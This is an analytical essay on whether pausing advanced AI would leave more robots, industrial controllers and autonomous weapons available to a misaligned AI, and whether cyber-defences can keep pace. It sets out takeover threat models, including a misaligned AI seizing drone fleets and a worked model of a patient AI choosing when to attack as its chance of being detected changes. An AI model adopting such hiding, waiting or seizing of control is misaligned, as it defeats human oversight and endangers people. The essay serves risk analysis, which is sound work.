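Kaj Sotala argues in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent if it has enough skill in certain crucial areas, such as hacking, biological warfare or manipulation. How much skill is enough depends on the world's defences. For instance, a given level of skill at designing pathogens is less dangerous in a world that can detect outbreaks and make vaccines quickly.

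Better defences can therefore offset the help that robots and automated factories give an AI. After a five-year delay, the world might be either easier or harder for an AI of the same ability to take over.

The size of the effect depends on how likely the AI was to succeed without the extra machinery. Suppose the extra machinery doubles the odds of a successful takeover, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

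| Chance of success in a sparse world | Chance of success in a dense world | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

When the change in the odds is small, the increase in the AI's chance of success is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the original chance. The increase is largest when *p* is 50 per cent and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 100 per cent. Infrastructure therefore matters most for AI of middling strength. An AI that could invent decisive new weapons would hardly need hijacked lorries, and one that people would catch within an hour could do little with them.

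Robots and automated factories might not change every AI's odds by the same factor, and could help a fairly weak AI more than the table suggests if physical reach was the main thing it lacked. Sotala distinguishes an AI that could dominate the world from one that could only cause a catastrophe, which he defines as at least ten million deaths. An AI with little chance of success might still kill that many people in a failed takeover attempt if it controlled enough vehicles or chemical plants.

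### Machines that people hand over

Sotala lists reasons why owners might set an AI free or give it power, including profit, pressure from competitors and confidence that it is safe. An AI might even gain control without formal authority. If a company's AI adviser had never been wrong, managers might not risk their jobs by ignoring it.

Most hardening does little in these cases. An AI with permission to operate the machines can reach all of them and needs no flaw or weak login, so the first two shares in the exposure formula are in effect 100 per cent. In the earlier example of 100,000 controllers, the result would be

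100,000 × 1 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20,000 exposed machines,

compared with 1,000 for an outside attacker. Moving the controllers to a private network would not reduce the 20,000 at all, but independent safeguards would.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) suggests measures for robots that differ in the same way. Robots could accept software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, which would stop an intruder from reprogramming them by radio but would not stop an AI the owner had installed. The paper's proposal to keep human-level AI out of robot controllers addresses that case. Physical limits also address it. A care robot with a weak grip cannot crush anyone, whoever controls it, and a robot without a powerful onboard computer can't run a large AI model if its connection fails.

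Vermeer and colleagues consider general-purpose robots riskier than specialised ones because a hijacker could make them do many more things. They warn that a single software update might one day put millions of robots under an enemy's control. In one of their scenarios, robots and drones carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while driverless vehicles block the roads to emergency crews. Repairs take longer because robots had replaced many of the people who knew how to do that work.

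Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that useful robots are often the dangerous ones. Customers pay for mobility, skilful hands and the ability to act alone, so limiting these features has an economic cost.

Sotala points out that, in the extreme case, whoever has authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human abilities.

### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision are the hardest case for anyone who wants to delay advanced AI. Unlike warehouse robots, which would make poor soldiers, they are already designed for violence. An AI in command of them also would not depend on human soldiers, who can refuse orders. During the August 1991 coup, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

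War also gives armies strong reasons to delegate decisions to machines. When an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, a drone that can finish the attack alone is more useful than one that can't.

Governments have not agreed on binding limits on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reports that humanitarian groups warn that military AI is advancing much faster than diplomacy. A two-year delay to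 advanced AI could therefore pass without any treaty on autonomous weapons.

An AI that seized a drone fleet might win a battle but be unable to hold a country, because drones run out of fuel and ammunition, and people still load, repair and transport most of them. It would also face the armed forces of other states, unless their AI systems joined it. Both limits weaken if armies automate their supply lines and come to rely on a few similar AI models.

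In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a stage at which AI production would go faster with no people involved. She writes that every country would by then depend on a fully automated military, and that a takeover would be "trivial" for AI. But AI at that stage would also be far more capable than people, so it might win without those militaries. Automated armies matter more when the AI in charge is less capable. A delay could lead to that situation if it held back more capable AI while armies kept automating with existing models.

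### An AI that waits

A misaligned AI might wait to attack even after it is able to. Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that an AI that does not age could spend decades earning people's trust and becoming part of their energy grids, hospitals, banks and supply chains. By the time it attacked, people would depend on it too much to resist. Karnofsky likewise expects hostile AI systems to behave well most of the time while people hand them more machines.

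If an AI can wait like this, building it early gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a company builds a misaligned superintelligence this year and it attacks in ten years. It will then have at least as much machinery to use as an AI built ten years from now, and probably more, because it could help people build robots in the meantime. Researchers will also have had ten fewer years to learn how to align it before it was built. The takeover argument against delay is strongest for an AI that must attack soon after it is built.

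An AI may have to strike soon because waiting is risky. People might discover its goals or replace it with a newer model, and another AI might act first. Sotala argues that rivals could push an AI into an attempt with poor odds if it expected those odds to get worse. As a simple model, suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of success today, and growing dependence adds two percentage points a year. It also runs a constant risk *h* each year of losing its opportunity. It does best to wait until

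2 points ÷ current chance of success = *h*.

If *h*, the risk that someone stops the AI, is 10 per cent a year, the AI waits five years, until an attack would have a 20 per cent chance of success. Because it may be stopped before then, its overall chance of taking over is about 12 per cent. If *h* is 20 per cent, it gains nothing by waiting and attacks at once, with a 10 per cent chance of success.

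A delay could therefore backfire if a patient, misaligned AI was already in use when the delay began. A ban on new models would remove some of the AI's rivals and keep it in service for longer. If that halved *h* to 5 per cent and the ban lasted long enough, the AI would wait 15 years, and its overall chance of taking over would rise to about 19 per cent. But researchers could also use the delay to learn to detect hidden goals, which would raise *h*. The net effect depends on whether their research raises *h* by more than the ban lowers it, and on how much machinery people put under the AI's control in the meantime.

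## Whether delaying AI also delays the infrastructure

Most connected infrastructure would keep growing even if developers stopped building stronger AI tomorrow. Solar panels, car chargers and ordinary factory robots do not depend on stronger AI. General-purpose robots depend on it more, and they could also help a misaligned AI most. The amount of extra machinery an advanced AI would find after a delay depends on the kind of machine, the form of the delay, and how much later the AI actually arrives.

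### What each form of delay leaves running

| Form of delay | What stops | What continues | Likely effect on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to training stronger models | Frontier training | Use of existing models, chip-making, robotics | Keeps growing, perhaps faster |
| Cap on computing power | Growth in AI chips or in their use | Existing chips and nearly all other machinery | General-purpose robots slow down; the rest grows |
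| Limit on deployment | Use of AI in chosen settings | Research inside AI companies | Slows where the limit applies |
| International ban | Large training runs and general AI research everywhere | Existing AI and specialised robots | Slower growth in some robots, but for the longest time |

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes several ways to slow American AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making the companies use all their computing power to serve existing models to customers. A milder version would reserve at least 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research.

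Neither rule would slow the spread of existing AI into machinery, and both might speed it up. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an unregulated company uses about 45 per cent of its computing power for customers. Raising that to 100 per cent would immediately give customers 2.2 times as much computing power. Existing models would probably become cheaper to use, as would automating a warehouse or a control room with them.

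An AI "pause" could slow robotics or speed it up, depending on the policy. If governments limit the supply of AI chips, everyone who trains models pays more, including companies that train robots. If governments only forbid frontier training, AI companies may buy fewer chips, which would make chips cheaper for robot makers.

Of the four forms of delay, only a limit on deployment acts directly on the machinery. A government could, for example, keep AI out of grid control rooms and weapons. But an AI company could continue training stronger models in private, so the limit would delay advanced AI only by reducing the company's income. It therefore works better alongside another form of delay than on its own.

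### What a detailed treaty would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful text for testing the premise. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The treaty proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last decades.

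The draft forbids training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than developers used for near-frontier models in 2025. Training with more than 10²² calculations needs approval from inspectors. People may keep using existing models, but owners of large groups of AI chips must move them into monitored data centres. If inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing, the owners must switch them off, which would also stop any machine that relied on a model running on them.

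Most connected infrastructure falls outside these rules. Member countries may trade ordinary advanced chips freely with one another, so manufacturers could keep producing inverters, chargers and industrial controllers. The draft permits and encourages research on "robotics for specific tasks", and it does not restrict research on industrial automation that avoids general intelligence. A technical body could let developers of self-driving vehicles exceed the main training limit. The draft does not exclude military uses from the specialised research it permits.

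General-purpose robots are a harder case because the draft restricts better methods for training general-purpose AI, and a humanoid meant to do any household chore is a borderline example. The treaty's research division would have to decide such cases. The draft also bans the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, which would slow the development of any robot that needs a powerful onboard computer.

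The training limits themselves would leave robot makers a lot of room. According to ameliakmichael, in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, the humanoid maker Figure uses an open model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The treaty would allow up to 10²³ calculations for further training of a model that already existed. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of data, so the limit is

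10²³ ÷ (6 × 7 × 10⁹) = about 2.4 trillion tokens.

That is probably far more robot data than any company has. Above about 240 billion tokens, though, the company would need the inspectors' approval and could use only approved techniques.

One of the treaty's rules might cover robots by accident. It applies to AI chips in one place with more than 1,280 gigabytes of combined memory, the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. If each warehouse robot carried an AI chip with 64 gigabytes, a warehouse with 21 robots would exceed the limit, and the treaty, read literally, would treat it as a data centre. The drafters were surely not thinking of robots, and negotiators would probably add an exemption.

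A ban might even push AI researchers into robotics. Scher and colleagues cite a centre that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work as a precedent for employing researchers who lose their jobs. Robotics for specific tasks would be an obvious field for them.

### Machines that grow without frontier AI

Demand for solar panels and chargers comes from electricity prices, climate policy and sales of electric cars. They run on ordinary software, and better chatbots would hardly affect how many people buy them. The same is true of smart thermostats and most industrial controllers. The third premise, that growth continues during a delay, is therefore close to certain for this equipment.

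It also holds for most factory robots. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that the large majority of industrial robots follow scripts or take commands from a human operator. A typical one welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Warehouse picking and food delivery do need robots that act on their own, but purpose-built systems already do these jobs well enough to make money.

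This supports the argument about attacks during the wait more than the argument about takeover, because the takeover argument depends more on general-purpose robots, whose numbers are less certain to grow during a delay.

### Would robots replace a tenth of manual labour?

Two participants on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how far robots would advance during a pause. One predicted that robots would replace at least 10 per cent of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause began by 2027. This participant argued that existing AI has enough general intelligence and that the remaining problems are expensive but ordinary engineering, with companies needing to decide which robots to mass-produce, train them for particular jobs and perhaps find more energy-efficient chips.

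The same participant thought robot makers had a reason to wait a year or two before choosing their designs, because newer AI would learn new jobs faster. A pause would remove that reason, so some companies might start mass production sooner.

The other participant did not expect robots to reach 10 per cent by 2030 with or without a pause. They pointed out that most advocates of a pause want to limit the supply of AI chips, which would make training robots more expensive. They accepted that a shortage of data holds robotics back more than a shortage of computing power does. But developers produce much of that data in simulations, which also need computing power. They concluded that limiting chips would still slow robotics, though less than it would slow language models.

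The forecast of 10 per cent looks too high. If 50 million Americans do mainly manual work, robots would have to do the work of 5 million people. Even if each robot did the work of two people, the country would need 2.5 million capable robots by 2030. Humanoid makers might ship 50,000 worldwide in 2026. To reach 2.5 million, shipments would have to quadruple every year through 2029, and more than half of the robots would have to go to the United States. Specialised robots could do some of the work, but probably not enough to reach 10 per cent. These figures don't settle whether a pause would slow the deployment of robots, which is the main question here.

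### How much robots depend on frontier models

Research on robotics supports part of each position. Frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, have had little effect on robots so far. Robot makers often use small open models to interpret instructions and recognise objects, and separate software to plan and control movement. As ameliakmichael explains, once a model can reliably identify the objects on a table, a better model does not necessarily help the robot pick them up.

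But the remaining problems look harder than ordinary engineering. Rivière and Denain say the main one is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence can unlock a door with a key, but it takes about five times as long as a person, and nobody has shown it working on other locks. On a set of similarly difficult tasks, the company's robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time. Robots have managed only small parts of flat-pack furniture assembly.

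Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, analysed 198 papers and found that robots perform better with more computing power, larger models and more training data. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, adds that large models are often too slow to run on the robot itself. Developers could shrink the models, which a pause need not prevent. They could also wait for better chips, but the draft treaty would prevent those.

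Robots may soon depend much more on frontier models. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of simulated robots and a real four-legged one. The combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for the later Claude Mythos Preview, though neither was trained to control robots. The models still did badly at direct control: the best completed only 5.5 per cent of its tasks with a robot arm, and none could make a collapsed humanoid stand up. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models manage fewer than one. They did far better when they supervised a separate controller that handled the movements.

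A stronger model might also improve robots indirectly. It could build simulations realistic enough to replace most real-world practice, or work out from ordinary videos how a robot should move. Ameliakmichael thinks either advance could cause a sudden jump in robotics, but that robots may instead need more real-world data. If general-purpose robots do need stronger frontier models, a halt to training would delay them for as long as it lasted.

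A halt would therefore leave factories and homes with mostly simple machines if it began before models could run general-purpose robots, but if it began just afterwards, companies would have years to install capable ones.

Even an early halt might not stop companies from selling robots with good bodies and poor software, as some humanoid makers do now. Cotra expects better AI to make such robots useful immediately, so the number built during a delay could matter more than how well they worked at the time.

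### The compute overhang

The last possibility resembles the compute overhang, an older argument against pausing AI. Suppose governments ban frontier training for five years while chip factories keep working. If computing power doubles every six months, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes, developers will have about 1,000 times (2¹⁰) as much when the ban ends. They could use it to make several years of progress very quickly, leaving researchers little time to study each new model.

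The chips in an overhang can't be used for training until the pause ends, and then they speed up AI development. Connected infrastructure, such as chargers and factory robots, is in use throughout the pause. It doesn't make AI more capable, but it changes what a capable AI can reach. Governments could also control the chips more easily, because about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The draft treaty allows limits on yearly AI chip production to prevent a stockpile. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that if the deal broke down, the two countries would destroy the computing power built after the deal. Nobody could destroy millions of solar panels and robots in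 this way, and few people would want to.

History offers little support for large overhangs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause that had an outside cause and was followed by rapid catching up. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War largely stopped progress in 1939, while engines kept improving. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years, but they never quite returned to the old trend before progress stopped again. A follow-up discussion of the post adds the US navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, but the navies of the other great powers showed nothing similar.

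AI Impacts suggests several reasons why a technology may not catch up quickly after a ban. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers leave a banned field, and companies make less of an input when a major customer stops buying it. AI companies are major buyers of advanced chips, so a pause would probably slow chip-making. A reader replied that AI may differ from most technologies because its progress may be limited mainly by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. AI Impacts' historical search is also weak evidence because so few governments have banned a technology completely and then allowed it again. It still seems plausible that AI would quickly make up some of the lost progress after a pause.

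Some of the factors that make an overhang less likely do not slow the growth of infrastructure. If governments extend a temporary ban, machinery has longer to accumulate. Investors who leave frontier AI might put some of their money into robots.

### Machinery when dangerous AI arrives

An overhang also shortens the delay itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Computing power quadruples each year, and research speed doubles as a result. Suppose a developer pauses for the first 12 months. In the model's units, the pause forgoes 2¹ − 1 = 1 unit of research, which the developer must make up later. The finishing date *t*, in years, satisfies

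2^*t* = 2^1.5 + 1 = 3.83, so *t* = 1.94 years, or about 23 months.

A 12-month pause therefore delays advanced AI by only about five months. In that time, a stock of robots that grows by 8 per cent a year would grow by about 3 per cent. The faster AI development catches up after a pause, the less extra machinery is installed before advanced AI arrives. Someone who uses both arguments against the same pause cannot assume that AI development catches up completely and also that advanced AI arrives years later.

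The argument about infrastructure requires comparing the infrastructure at two arrival dates. Suppose, without a delay, advanced AI arrives in 2030, when the world has 10 million robots of some kind. With a delay, it arrives in 2035, and the number of robots has grown by 10 per cent a year to 16 million. The delay means that there are 6 million more robots when the AI arrives.

A comparison within the same calendar year gives a different answer. Without a delay, advanced AI might help people build 100 million of these robots by 2035, compared with 16 million in this example if AI is delayed. That difference matters if the AI waits several years before it attacks, but it does not refute the claim that a delayed AI has more robots available when it arrives.

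Opponents of delay can make the reverse mistake by taking a forecast of rapid growth that assumes AI keeps improving and applying it to a world in which AI has stopped improving. Suppose the number of robots would grow by 30 per cent a year with better AI but by 10 per cent without it. Over a five-year delay, the number would grow by a factor of 1.6, but someone who used the faster rate would predict a factor of 3.7.

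For any class of machine,

stock at arrival with delay ÷ stock at arrival without delay = (1 + *g*)^*D*,

where *g* is the yearly growth rate during the delay and *D* is the number of years by which AI arrives later. If growth depended entirely on better AI, *g* would be zero and delay would add nothing. A delay reduces the stock only if people remove machines faster than they install them.

| How much later AI arrives | Example | Machines growing 8% a year | Machines growing 20% a year |
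|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | One-year pause, then rapid catching up | 1.03 times as many | 1.08 times |
| 6 months | The United States halts alone | 1.04 times | 1.10 times |
| 5 years | A medium-length international halt | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 years | *AI 2040* | 2.2 times | 6.2 times |

The six-month figure is Scher and colleagues' estimate of how soon the nearest Chinese company would catch up if the United States paused alone. Few kinds of machine increase in number by 20 per cent a year for a decade, so the last figure in the table is probably too high. The growth of infrastructure is therefore a weak objection to a short pause but a more serious one to a halt of a decade or longer, especially if the halt leaves robotics unrestricted, as the draft treaty mostly would.

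## Whether defences improve faster than exposure grows

Defenders can use a delay to secure machinery, but owners also put more machinery online while it lasts. Write *C* for connected capability, the total physical capability of the machines on networks, and *s* for the share of it that an attacker could reach and misuse. Exposure is *C* × *s*, so for small yearly changes

growth of exposure ≈ growth of *C* − rate at which *s* falls.

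Suppose the number of machines of a given type grows by 8 per cent a year. If the share that can be misused falls by 10 per cent a year (from 50 per cent to 45 per cent in the first year, for example), exposure will be 13 per cent lower after a five-year delay. If the share falls by only 3 per cent a year, exposure will be 26 per cent higher. A longer delay would make either change larger.

The exploitable share of machines can also rise while the machines stay the same, because it depends on what attackers know. A flaw does no harm until somebody finds it, and AI makes flaws easier to find, so the share tends to rise if defenders do nothing.

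### Whether software gets safer with age

Software gets safer over time if people fix flaws faster than they add new ones. The security engineer Eric Rescorla doubted that fixing flaws achieves much. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), he examined published flaws in several operating systems and found little evidence that people discovered fewer as the software aged. There may be so many flaws that fixing a few hundred hardly reduces the total. Attackers would then rarely find the same flaw as a researcher, and publishing a fix might mainly help them break into computers whose owners had not installed it.

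Ozment and Schechter got a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced each reported flaw in the operating system OpenBSD back to the version that introduced it. Over seven and a half years, reports of flaws in the original code fell from about 19 a year to 9, a decline of roughly 10 per cent a year. Progress was still slow. The median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years, even though OpenBSD's developers care about security far more than most.

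A 10 per cent decline looks like enough to offset the growth in industrial robots, though not in public chargers. But an attacker needs only one working flaw. If a device has 20 flaws and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of knowing each one, the chance of getting in is

1 − 0.9^20 = 88 per cent.

Removing half of the flaws lowers that to 65 per cent, and removing three-quarters lowers it to 41 per cent. Early repairs to a badly flawed device therefore reduce exposure by a much smaller proportion than the share of flaws they remove.

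Google reduced security flaws faster in Android, its phone software, by switching to safer programming languages for new code. Many of the worst flaws in Android were memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory assigned to it, sometimes letting an attacker run other code. C and C++ allow such mistakes, while newer languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them. Google counted 223 memory-safety flaws in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022, an average fall of more than a quarter a year. Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024.

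Google left most of the old code alone. Its engineers estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than new code, because people have had time to find the worst ones. Once new code stopped adding flaws, ordinary maintenance reduced the number in the old code.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to the US Congress, Meserole (2026) suggests that AI could also rewrite old software in safer languages. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group of AI developers. But testing and installing the new software on industrial equipment would still be slow.

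### Old equipment and new devices

Phones are an unusually favourable case because most people replace them within a few years and many makers send updates over the air. A plant owner who keeps controllers for 25 years replaces about 4 per cent of them each year. At that rate, the owner would replace a fifth of the old controllers during a five-year delay, and three-fifths would still be in place after a ten-year delay.

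Owners can update equipment without replacing it, but they often take a long time. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang et al., 2017) tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices on the public internet and found that fewer than 30 per cent were patched within 60 days of a flaw being announced. Offices are slow too, with organisations taking about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, according to Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report*.

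Plant managers often have good reasons to delay updates. They have to stop the process to install one, and they may need the manufacturer's approval to keep a warranty. Unsupported products get no updates, so their owners have to isolate them or throw them away. The discontinued Sunny WebBoxes still online suggest that owners often do neither.

Meanwhile, new devices can add flaws faster than owners remove them. Suppose a country has 100,000 devices, 40 per cent of them with a usable flaw. During the year owners repair a tenth of the flawed ones and install 20,000 new devices, 30 per cent of which are flawed:

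40,000 − 4,000 + 6,000 = 42,000 flawed devices.

The flawed share has fallen from 40 per cent to 35, which a report on "the state of security" could truthfully describe as an improvement, but attackers have 2,000 more flawed devices to choose from. The number of flawed devices falls only if fewer than 20 per cent of new devices are flawed. If owners kept installing 20,000 devices a year and repairing at the same rate, that number would eventually level off at 60,000, or at 10,000 if only 5 per cent of new devices were flawed. In the long run, making new devices safe matters more than repairing old ones a little faster, as it did for Android.

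Buyers have little reason to insist on secure devices when somebody else suffers the attack. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers, largely by trying factory passwords. Attackers used them to flood other organisations' servers with traffic, while the cameras mostly kept working for their owners.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

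In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they can repair important software before attackers have similar models. After a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) later reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some partners and counts discoveries rather than repairs.

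Outsiders can follow the repairs only in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic itself scans this software and publishes a running count. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares that count with a critic's figures.

| Open-source flaws, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's scans | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
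| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired by the maintainers | 629 |

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 15 of them since early September, and calls this "a staggering failure". Cornelißen explains that 217 counts the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's records, while 629 also includes flaws that maintainers repaired but that were not marked that way. The larger number is the better measure of safety, but it is only 12 per cent of the flaws reported and less than 2 per cent of those found.

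By May, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14 per cent. Anthropic expected many more repairs to follow, since most of the reports were recent. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, and he objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. The May and November percentages are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes minor flaws, but there is no sign in them that maintainers are catching up.

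There are too few people to handle vulnerability reports. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Checking false reports also takes time. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as minor and had nine left to assess.

People repair flaws much faster when they own the code or can trust the reports they receive. Anthropic says companies used another of its models to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. Cornelißen's small project checks every flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have repaired 80 per cent of the 120 it has reported. Paying more people to check reports would probably help open-source software more at present than a better flaw-finding model would. If so, a pause on stronger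 models would do these defenders little harm and give them time to work through the backlog.

Glasswing also offers some evidence on Rescorla's doubt. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. If so, attackers with similar models will find many of them too, and repairing them is worth the effort. However, only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic are known to have been used in real attacks, so most may not have been very useful to attackers.

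An organisation that tests its own systems can find weaknesses quickly. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week trial in which the institute had several models attack its own research platform, which runs on rented cloud computers. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access. One found a five-step route to other people's data for less than £150 in computing costs. The whole trial cost under £1,000, not counting staff time, and the institute fixed the weaknesses it found.

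Staff time was the larger expense. Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most staff time because experienced engineers had to separate the real dangers from many exaggerated ones. A small water company may not employ anyone who could do that. Meserole lists small, under-resourced water and energy operators among those most at risk from AI-assisted attacks, since attackers may once have thought them not worth the effort.

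AISI ran the trial on a staging copy, a duplicate of the platform without real users or data, so a mistake could not interrupt anyone's work. Few water companies have a duplicate plant to test on, and a good simulation is the nearest substitute. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes one at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In summer 2025, researchers had a model imitate known attacks on a simulated water-treatment plant. They estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Engineers can now change the defences and run the same attack again the same day, which used to be impractical.

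### Why physical plants fall behind

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that threats and countermeasures in largely digital fields could both move at the speed of AI. This applies only partly to industrial controllers, because their flaws are in software but their owners may be able to repair them only when the plant is shut down.

Suppose defenders take 90 days to find a flaw in a plant's systems and 30 days to write and check a fix, then wait 300 days for the plant's next maintenance shutdown. Now suppose AI makes the first two steps, which are digital, ten times as fast.

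| Step | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 90 days | 9 days |
| Write and check a fix | 30 days | 3 days |
| Wait for the shutdown and install it | 300 days | 300 days |
| Total | 420 days | 312 days |

With AI, the plant gets its fix after 312 days instead of 420, which is 26 per cent sooner. If attackers find the flaw as quickly as defenders do, and take as long to write an attack as defenders take to write a fix, their attack is ready after 12 days instead of 120. The plant is therefore still open to attack for 300 days. If AI also finds ten times as many flaws, about ten times as many will be open to attack at any moment.

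Staff can install every waiting fix during a single maintenance shutdown, so a long backlog need not mean a long shutdown. The number of unpatched flaws would also fall in later years if the supply of undiscovered flaws ran down, as it slowly did in OpenBSD.

Repairs for some equipment must also go through the manufacturer. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software that Anthropic says billions of devices use. Its developers have repaired the flaw, but each device keeps it until the manufacturer builds the repaired version into an update and the owner installs that update. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the device doesn't get the repair.

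A published fix can even help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals what was wrong. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that attackers now use AI to work backwards from fixes. It also quotes Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, who says AI is not as good at writing fixes as at exploiting flaws. AI may get better at writing fixes, but that would not make much difference to a plant unless the fixes were also installed there.

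### Fixes that cause outages

Installing every fix immediately, with little testing, would shorten the 300 days but could cause outages. In November 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network that carries classified messages. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had failed to restart after staff repaired flaws in PHP, a common programming language. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reports three days of disruption.

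AI's role in this is uncertain. Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, prompting urgent calls for updates. But Matishak wrote in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, two days before his report on the recovery, that nobody yet knew whether AI or a person had found the flaw that led to the NSA's repairs.

Several other large outages happened that month, and not all of them can be blamed on hurried repairs. The government said it had no sign that they were connected or that an attacker had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, though it did not say what the fix was for. A week of testing might not catch a defect that takes months to appear. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades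 of underinvestment and technical debt, meaning the shortcuts and postponed upgrades that make old systems hard to change. If that is right, waiting another five years without investing would make the next round of repairs riskier.

A plant manager has to weigh the risk of a bad fix against the risk of an attack. Suppose that installing a fix today has a 2 per cent chance of stopping the plant for a day, that careful testing would remove this risk, and that an attack in the meantime would stop the plant for ten days. Installing it today is better if the chance of an attack during testing is above

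0.02 × 1 ÷ 10 = 0.2 per cent.

As AI makes attacks more likely, managers at more plants will accept more accidental outages in exchange for fewer attacks. A delay that slowed the improvement of attackers' tools would give managers more time to test.

### What the rules require

Governments can oblige manufacturers and operators to act, but most rules have long transition periods and apply mainly to new products.

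| Rule | What it covers | Timing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most new products with software or a network connection | Reporting duties from September 2026; main requirements from December 2027 | Most products sold earlier; cars and medical devices, which have separate rules |
| UN Regulation 155, as the EU applies it | Cars, vans, lorries and buses | New models from July 2022; all new vehicles from July 2024 | Vehicles already on the road |
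| North American grid standards | Larger power stations, substations and control centres | A check for security updates at least every 35 days | Most local power lines; home solar equipment |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must sell new products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates for as long as they expect the products to be in use, normally at least five years. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products. Some controllers can run for 25 years, and it is not yet clear how long their makers will say they expect them to be in use.

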